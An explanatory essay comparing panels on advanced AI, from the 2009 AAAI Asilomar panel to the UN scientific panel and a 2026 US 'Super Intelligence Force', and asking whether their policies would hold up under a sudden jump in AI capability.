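# Government and academic panels on advanced AI: what they have recommended, and whether their policies could survive a sudden transition

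## What these panels are and what they are asked to foresee

A panel on advanced AI is a group of experts or officials convened by a scientific society, a legislature, a president or an international body to advise on what very capable AI may do and what governments should do about it. It may be called a commission, a committee, an expert group or a task force, and it cannot pass laws. At least ten such panels have worked on the question since 2008. Their advice has ranged from reassuring the public, to funding a national race for the most capable systems, to negotiating international limits. It differs partly because of who convened each panel and what the panel was free to say, and partly because the panels disagree, often about how fast AI will change things and how much warning anyone will get.

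### Five kinds of panel

The earliest of the ten was a study by a professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eric Horvitz, then its president, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them AI researchers, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. AAAI asked them to consider the nature and timing of future successes in AI, including the prospect that computers might surpass human intelligence. A professional society can recommend whatever it likes, but no government has to follow its recommendations. It is also awkward to ask researchers whether their own research is dangerous.

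That panel led to a standing academic study known as AI100 (Horvitz, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). AI100 has an endowment at Stanford University and a standing committee that appoints a new panel every five years, for at least a century. The first panel had 17 members from universities, companies and research institutes. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (AI100, 2016), deliberately covers only how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, excluding military uses. The standing committee invited later panels to judge what the first panel's forecasts got right and wrong.

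A parliament sets a legislated commission's questions and deadline, and can turn its answers into law. The US Congress created one for AI and national security in 2018. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues for another. It would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent experts, and would have six months to produce an initial report. Her precedents are the commission that rethought US intelligence after the Cold War and the one that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Including legislators makes the advice more likely to become law, but it probably also keeps the advice close to what they already find acceptable.

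In international scientific assessments, governments ask for evidence but make the decisions themselves. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned one such assessment, and its second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts guided that edition, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The other assessment body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, allows no more than two from any one country or employer, and excludes military AI from its work. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.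 The Trump administration objected to the panel, calling the selection nontransparent and refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies.

The last kind of panel, the executive task force, is the closest to government decision-makers. On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Its members are mostly serving officials, with a few outsiders such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. They have 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and one of their questions is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government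 about security breaches. Officials on such a task force can act on their own advice immediately, within their existing powers, but new duties for companies would generally need Congress to act. Two Democratic representatives criticised the task force on roughly that ground.

Some of these panels share members, so when two of them agree, they may be repeating the opinion of the same people. Five of the 17 members of the first AI100 panel, including its chair, had also been on the AAAI panel. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN panel.

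### Advice, evidence and consensus

The AAAI panel, AI100, the congressional commissions and the task force all recommend particular government actions, but the two international assessments may not. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In practice, a panel under that rule can report that a safeguard fails, or that nobody has the means to check a company's claims, but it can't say what governments should do about it. For example, the UN panel finds that the institutions needed for independent testing of AI models "remain embryonic", while Baird, who is under no such rule, wants the government to require independent reviewers inside the companies right away.

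The line between findings and recommendations is less clear than the rule suggests. The UN panel also writes that realising AI's benefits requires good governance, and that closing the gaps it found requires sustained investment in the capacity of member states. Most readers would take that for a recommendation. The rule is still useful because it lets governments that disagree about regulation fund and read the same document, and a panel that had to agree on remedies might never have agreed on the facts.

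The need for consensus is a separate constraint, and it may matter more for the question of sudden change. The UN panel's findings represent a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A drafter who needs 40 people to accept a sentence will tend to widen its range, put "may" where some members would have written "will", and drop whatever only a few believe. The AAAI panel's text shows signs of similar compromise. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about runaway machine intelligence, then added that some panelists wanted more research to define the idea properly. Readers can't tell how many panelists wanted this or how worried they were.

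What survives this process deserves more trust than an individual's opinion. Scientists from the United States, China and Russia all sit on the UN panel, and its text warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. But an abrupt transformation is almost by definition a minority forecast, since a majority that expected it would already have built it into the trend. A consensus text will tend to understate exactly that kind of event. (The *International AI Safety Report* is partly an exception, because its chair, rather than the whole group, has ultimate responsibility for the content.)

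### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, which involve thinking rather than physical work. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly stricter standard, "all or almost all" such tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions that use other measures: AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical worker, AI that matches people across ten domains of ability taken from psychological testing, AI that acts with a given degree of autonomy, and AI that has a given effect on the whole economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes human-level AI from AI that could replace workers throughout the economy, because the second would also need to do physical work.

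The choice of definition matters for policy. Current systems are very good at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones, so AI will probably meet the different definitions years apart. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no clear starting date.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Since September 29, 2026, the term has had a second, official meaning in the United States. An executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and, for now, gives the new term the old one's legal definition. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is therefore a task force on AI in general, and its name is not evidence of whether superintelligence in the older sense is near.

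The idea that superintelligence could arrive quickly goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

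Good's argument shows that improvement could continue without human designers, but not that it would speed up. It would speed up only if each generation made the next one easier or quicker to build. Instead, the easy improvements may run out, or large experiments may take months however clever the experimenter. Good started from a machine that beats everyone at everything, but a feedback loop requires only AI that is useful enough in AI research. In the modern version of the argument, Bengio and colleagues say that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier.

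### Fast growth, accelerating growth and a jump

A discontinuous transition is a change in AI's capability or effects that is much larger and faster than the earlier trend implied and leaves little time to adjust. People often use "sudden" for three patterns that should be distinguished because each comes with a different amount of warning.

One common measure of AI agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues give about 2.5 hours for the best models of 2025, at a 50% success rate on software tasks, with a doubling roughly every seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 64 times longer, or six doublings. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, then n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)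 months. If the pace is constant, they take n × d months.

If growth is fast but steady, AI will be able to do month-long tasks after six doublings of seven months each, or 42 months. Extending the trend line is enough to predict this. The main uncertainty is the doubling time, which the UN panel puts at four to seven months. At four months, the wait falls to 24 months.

If growth accelerated so that each doubling took 20% less time than the last (an invented figure, for illustration), six doublings would take about 26 months instead of 42. Even an unlimited series of doublings would fit inside 35 months. No real process would follow the curve that far, but the example shows how acceleration shortens the warning time. The first two doublings would take 7 months and 5.6 months, a difference that could easily pass for measurement noise, so most of the warning time would be gone before the acceleration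 was clear.

In a true jump, one new model would go from 2.5 hours to 160, making 42 months of expected progress in a single release. Extrapolating the trend would not predict this, whatever its slope. Any warning would have to come from another source, perhaps theory or people inside the laboratory that built the model.

How much notice governments need depends on how slowly they move. Baird describes a private task force that convened in April 2002 and within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. The 9/11 Commission took up its ideas over the following 20 months, and they became law only after that. The whole process took more than two years, even with the public demanding action. By the arithmetic above, governments would have time for such a process if growth held steady at a doubling every seven months, but not if it held steady at a doubling every four months or accelerated.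 If there were a jump, they would have only the policies already in place.

The scenarios now before governments mostly leave out a sudden jump in AI progress. Bengio and colleagues present four paths to 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and compare each to a historical example. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It could continue at a steady pace, like Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. Even on the fastest path, progress speeds up gradually, without a sudden jump.

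AI's capabilities and its effects can also change at different speeds. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI which matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely, so the public might experience a sudden advance in the laboratory as a gradual change. Conversely, steady progress inside a company would look sudden to everyone outside it if the company held back a model for a long time and then released it, or if the model leaked. The UN panel observes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk limits.

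### The panels, and where they part

| Date | Panel | Convener | Question asked | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures | President of AAAI | What would long-term success in AI mean, and are the fears sound? | Radical outcomes are unlikely; work on nearer problems |
| 2015–16 | AI100, first study panel | AI100 standing committee | How will AI affect a North American city by 2030? | No imminent threat; build expertise in government |
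| 2018–21 | National Security Commission on AI | US Congress | What does AI demand of US national security? | The country is unprepared; invest to stay ahead |
| 2020–21 | AI100, second study panel | AI100 standing committee | What has changed, and what is worrying? | AI has left the laboratory; attend to its present harms |
| 2023–24 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General | How should the world govern AI? | Create a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
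| 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | US Congress | How does China affect US security? | Fund a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI |
| 2025 | Expert panel on AGI | Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly | What should the UN do about AGI? | Hold a special session of the General Assembly |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | What can general-purpose AI do, and how can its risks be managed? | Risks are growing; the path to 2030 is deeply uncertain |
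| July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | What does the science show about opportunities, risks and impacts? | Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | How can the US keep its lead and respond to AI risks? | Report due in early 2027 |

The panels disagree on four points, the oldest of which is whether to act now. Selman later described the AAAI panel's mood, in *Intelligence Explosion*, as favoring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". The newer assessments describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early means relying on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late.

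They also disagree about whether a national lead or restraint should come first. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes Clayton, via the Wall Street Journal, as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." The argument is that whoever leads will be best placed to deal with the dangers. That argument is weaker if the danger comes from the race itself. The UN's 2025 panel on AGI looked to joint action by states. Baird wants both an American lead and agreements with China, which may be hard to combine.

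Another disagreement is over who should check the companies. Officials told the Journal that the task force would treat industry as the primary manager of AI's risks, while Baird wants government safety reviews and audit mechanisms. The UN panel's finding about embryonic institutions is a problem especially for Baird's position, because the inspectors it would rely on don't yet exist.

The shape of the curve of AI progress matters most to whether policy made in advance can last. A compute threshold, for example, is a rule that applies to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if training methods keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A threshold that covered every dangerous model when it became law would by then miss many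 of them, even with steady growth and no sudden jump.

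## The view that advanced AI needs no special policy yet

The oldest position among these panels is that governments don't yet need policies designed for superintelligence or for a loss of human control over AI. Its supporters want officials to work on the problems AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy, insecure software and unclear legal liability, and they expect this work to be good preparation for stranger problems. In 2009 they argued mainly that AI was improving slowly. Present supporters accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that the effects would spread slowly and that drastic restrictions would do more harm than good.

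### Scepticism in a slow-moving field

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had three subgroups, which conferred by email and phone for several months before meeting at Asilomar on February 21 and 22, 2009. One studied the pace of AI and fears about control. Another studied ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw. On the panel's web page, Horvitz and Selman listed the third subgroup's subject as "potentially disruptive advances". In their interim report that August, the corresponding subgroup covers "shorter-term challenges", so the panel seems to have moved towards nearer problems as it worked.

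The subgroup on control reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, along with popular predictions of utopia and catastrophe. Horvitz and Selman report that panelists were sceptical of an explosion and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave. A minority wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish the forms it might take, and study how likely and how risky each would be. The subgroup advised telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

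These suggestions are hard to reconcile. If nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for telling the public that the likelihood was low. The interim report gives no technical argument for this reassurance, which rests mainly on the experience of people who had worked on AI for decades and found it hard. That experience is decent evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the next few decades.

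The panel treated malicious use differently. Its chairs knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI methods this way, but panelists could picture malware that studied its victims for a long time and then acted in secret. They recommended defensive research in security and cryptography before any evidence of such attacks appeared, so they had no objection in principle to preparing for a harm that hadn't happened yet. They probably made this recommendation because everyone understood how malware does damage, and because better computer security would be useful even if such malware never appeared. Later versions of this view rely heavily on that kind of benefit.

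Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its history. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report, but said the circumstances were otherwise different. The biologists had only just learned to modify genetic material, events were moving fast, and they met soon after a moratorium on the research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

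This contrast makes urgency depend on what a field can already do. That rule is sensible when new abilities arrive a little at a time, but it would fail in a sudden jump, because researchers would still be reporting gradual progress the day before.

### The same policies either way

By 2016 it was harder to call AI's progress disappointing. According to the National Science and Technology Council's White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the best system's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. Both the council and the first AI100 panel still advised against building policy around superintelligence, but for different reasons.

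The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. It expected techniques to advance gradually, which would make adaptation easier, although it allowed that a small improvement could occasionally produce a "game-changing" application. It also warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting missteps would slow AI down or drive it underground, and would hinder work on safety.

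The AI100 panel made three policy recommendations. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise, since officials without it may block a useful application or take a company's word that a dangerous one is safe. They should also remove legal obstacles to outside research on AI systems. US laws on computer fraud and copy protection left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take a company's system apart to study it. Finally, public and private funders should spend more on studying AI's effects on society.

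The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ between fields such as medicine and aviation. It preferred to leave each industry to its own regulator. It also favoured broad legal duties with tough transparency requirements over detailed rules, citing a study of privacy law in which companies in Spain and France responded to detailed rules by trying to avoid fines rather than protect privacy.

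That argument depends on the state of AI in 2016. The panel observed that there was no "general purpose" AI and that each application took years of specialised research. Doctors, programmers and criminals now use the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A medical regulator can still set rules for the doctors, but no single industry's regulator is responsible for the model.

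The White House report makes a more durable argument. Written by the council that coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, it said that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The report put general AI at least decades away, but its main reason was that the right near- and medium-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said governments should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

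If one policy is best whether or not a danger is real, a government can adopt it without knowing the probability of the danger. This argument is strong where it applies, but it stops applying once some measure is worth taking only if the danger is real, such as a plan for halting the training of a model that its developers can't control. The council wrote "almost exactly" but didn't say what the exceptions were.

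The council's forecast was weaker than its reasoning. Its covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. Yet the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who accepted both forecasts would have to place most of that probability in the roughly four years between 2036 and 2040. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. But that casts as much doubt on the council's own forecast as on the survey.

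Perhaps for this reason, the council also wanted a lookout. It asked its own subcommittee to track milestones in AI and report regularly to senior officials, asked the government to watch other countries' progress, and asked companies to warn officials when a milestone was near. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a single system that handles broad, loosely structured work, such as a robot that does all the housecleaning a person does
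- one method that replaces several separate ones
- a solution to a specific technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish would pick up Chinese and French, or Russian poetry, much faster

The council recognized that commercial laboratories still published most of their findings, and that monitoring would become harder if competition made them secretive.

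For a while, people who disagreed completely about superintelligence could still ask for the same policies, and those who worried about it welcomed the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few days before the report came out, had argued along similar lines that governments lacked AI expertise, partly because companies paid so much better, and that closer links between officials and the field would help with both near and distant threats.

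Agreeing was easy because the requests were modest. By 2023 politicians were discussing an international agency for AI, and the sceptics began to stress what such steps would displace. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy institute, called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and technically disputed. It observed that the coming British summit at Bletchley Park would centre on "safety" rather than on democracy, privacy, labour or human rights. It argued that leaders could avoid diverting resources by concentrating on AI's more gradual problems. This is a fair point about officials' time, which is limited, but it is less persuasive about money, since a government can afford to study more than one problem.

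### What the 2025 survey measured

Sceptics often cite a survey from AAAI's second presidential panel on AI's future. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and wrote chapters on 17 topics. Seven panel members, including Horvitz and Selman, had also served on the 2008–09 panel. AAAI (2025) also surveyed the wider research community and got 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

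Van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. But respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, who may not be typical.

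The headlines went beyond what the researchers were asked. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the question to language models, and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* extended the result to the whole field. But the survey question was about whether a method would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea could expect that idea next year or in fifty years, and would give the same answer either way. The survey is therefore little evidence of how long governments have.

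The 2025 panel also sees a need for new policy. Its chapter on ethics and safety, led by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, calls the risks more urgent than before and finds that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them". The chapter also suggests that AI researchers used to be calm partly because they had learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when grand promises failed and other computer scientists lost respect for the field. If that is right, the reassurance of 2009 was partly a professional habit and should count for less as evidence.

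Models have improved a great deal since the survey. AAAI lists ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, as one measure of general capability. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. Later models have scored far higher, though AAAI warned that results on such tests may not carry over to new kinds of task. Developers have changed their training methods as well as the scale of training, so the majority may have been right that scale alone was not enough. This hardly matters for policy, because governments have to deal with the capabilities however developers obtained them.

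### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the view its present form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

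"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the disagreement between its camp and people worried about superintelligence is unlikely to end soon. It also argues that compromise would fail, because some policies that would help if one camp is right would do harm if the other is. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would mostly create monopolies and give governments and companies more power over everyone else. Publishing models openly would spread the means of defence, but it could also release something that nobody can control.

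Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call their general strategy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Many of their recommendations are meant to be useful in any future, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building expertise in government, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, setting up early-warning systems, and helping defenders such as software companies adopt AI. They also recommend, more cautiously, promoting competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

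They mainly criticize non-proliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). They doubt that governments could enforce these policies. The knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious users can ignore a licensing rule, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year to have the same effect.

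Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that non-proliferation can make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products run on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, just as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only the employees of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. And a country that relied on keeping models secret would be very vulnerable if someone stole or leaked one. They would rather defend the places where an attack does its damage, for example by restricting dangerous biological materials, which works whether or not the attacker used AI.

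A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument applies only to safety laws that the two see as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and does not rule out laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but not their views on safety. They agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They also accept that limiting access to the most capable models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But because open-weight models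 are only months behind the best closed ones, they think restrictions can gain a few months at most.

They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They cite US controls on encryption software as a warning. The government restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

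Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for resilience. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match, yet they strengthened defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The newest models cast some doubt on this precedent. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but not enough on their own. They acknowledge that AI might give attackers the advantage again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would then be at real risk.

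### Preparing for something unlikely

Even if a sudden transformation is improbable, it might be bad enough to be worth preparing for. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, made this objection to the 2009 panel in a comment printed with the 2012 edition of Horvitz and Selman's report. Arel thought that a conceptual breakthrough might come fairly soon. Instead of dismissing human-level AI, he wanted researchers to assume that it was plausible and ask practical questions, such as how long people would have before they could no longer steer it, and how to keep it from adversaries. Simply dismissing such scenarios, he wrote, might prove a historic mistake. (Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who wrote about a coming "singularity", was more relaxed in a comment beside Arel's. He thought that more and more people would join the effort as time passed, mostly for happy reasons.)

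The objection is that preparing for a disaster can be worthwhile even if the disaster is unlikely. Preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the disaster, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. If, purely for illustration, the probability is 1%, the loss is $10 trillion and preparation would prevent 10% of it, a government should be willing to spend up to $10 billion, even though there is a 99% chance that the disaster never happens.

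Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation itself rather than the numbers put into it. An insurer can estimate p for car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work it out from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so people's estimates of p often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think non-proliferation might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case r would be negative. Finally, C includes restrictions on liberty, which they think a democracy shouldn't impose based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

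The point about r is the most convincing part of this reply. If nobody knows whether a measure reduces the danger or increases it, a large L is no reason to adopt it. The point about p is weaker, because someone who says that no estimate of the probability has any foundation can't also reassure people that the probability is low. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* finds a similar gap in the reasoning, since gradual effects wouldn't imply that AI will behave like earlier technologies. The essay nevertheless allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a technology this unusual makes it especially important not to slow down defence.

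Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models is harder to reconcile with their own principles. They want policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong, but they say that open release might do such harm. Their safeguard is that policymakers should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a new policy would affect only later models. By their own test, governments should adopt the measures that help in any future and be much slower to encourage the open release of the most capable models.

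The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is a form of preparation, so they and Arel could agree on most of it. The remaining question is whether governments will carry it out. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." By 2026 he and Kapoor were calling governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They attribute this to resilience needing legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the US government handles badly, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to end up resorting to restrictions anyway.

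## The view that a national lead is the best preparation

Three American commissions want the United States to get ahead of China in AI and stay ahead, which they regard as the country's best preparation for whatever advanced AI turns out to do. President Trump has since given the Super Intelligence Force the same aim. The commissions mean different things by a lead. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted a lead in research, chips and skilled people. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to race for AGI. The third commission, convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cared as much about how widely Americans use AI as about who builds the best model.

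### Why a lead might matter

The argument for a national lead begins with the claim that advanced AI would bring economic and military power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains this claim in full, although it goes on to reject a race for dominance. AI agents that can do skilled work turn capital into labour, so a country's economic strength would depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it had to run the agents. Military strength would follow, because AI that speeds up research in general also speeds up weapons research. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, and technology that could reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding.

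The next premise is that a rival will build the technology anyway. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) describes a Chinese plan, in place since 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030, with timelines and funding. If China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does, American restraint can't prevent that and would only affect who has the technology first.

Finally, the leader gets to set the rules. Its companies shape the technical standards, its allies buy its systems, and its ideas about privacy and surveillance spread with those systems. This is a reasonable account of an ordinary lead, but people can easily extend it to a much larger lead, in which the first country to build superintelligence dictates terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. A two-year advantage in chips or software is good evidence that a country can influence standards,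 but hardly any evidence that it could get or keep a monopoly.

The first premise also has less research behind it than its prominence suggests. In August 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) observed that AGI's effect on US-China competition had still received relatively little rigorous attention, and it described its own method as "informed speculation".

### A lead in research, chips and people

Congress created NSCAI in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how to advance AI to meet the country's security needs. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, Congress also told it to look at competitiveness, the workforce, military risks and ethics. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary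 of defence, was vice chair. The other members included Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, and Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell cloud computing to the government. Those business interests are probably relevant to the commission's later recommendation of public spending on cloud computing.

NSCAI's commissioners published recommendations while they worked, and Congress had enacted some of them before the *Final Report* came out in March 2021. The *Final Report* warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners thought the government was neither organised nor funded to compete.

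They wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That implies $2 billion in 2022 and a sixteenfold rise in four years. They also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes and create a shared national infrastructure of computing power and data to give more researchers access to AI.

They called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to making the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. They proposed a digital service academy to train government employees, a civilian reserve corps of technologists, thousands of university fellowships, and easier access to visas and green cards for highly skilled immigrants.

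The United States had come to rely almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. NSCAI set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology, with several sources of advanced manufacturing at home. It also wanted to slow China down by coordinating with allies on export controls for the equipment used to make advanced chips. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, to write and oversee a single strategy.

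The plan also called for some restraint. NSCAI wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also recommended talks with competitors on how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in American interests.

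AGI hardly figured in any of this. In the draft, the commissioners expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy and on security, but thought the breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still wanted the country to work towards them. They also acknowledged in the draft that few people five years earlier had predicted programs that write almost like humans, and repeated this in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report. Since the field had just surprised its own experts, the commissioners had little reason to be confident that more general AI was decades away.

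### A race for AGI

Less than four years after that draft, another commission, USCC, asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The request was the first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for. Congress created USCC in 2000, and the commission reports every year on what trade with China means for national security.

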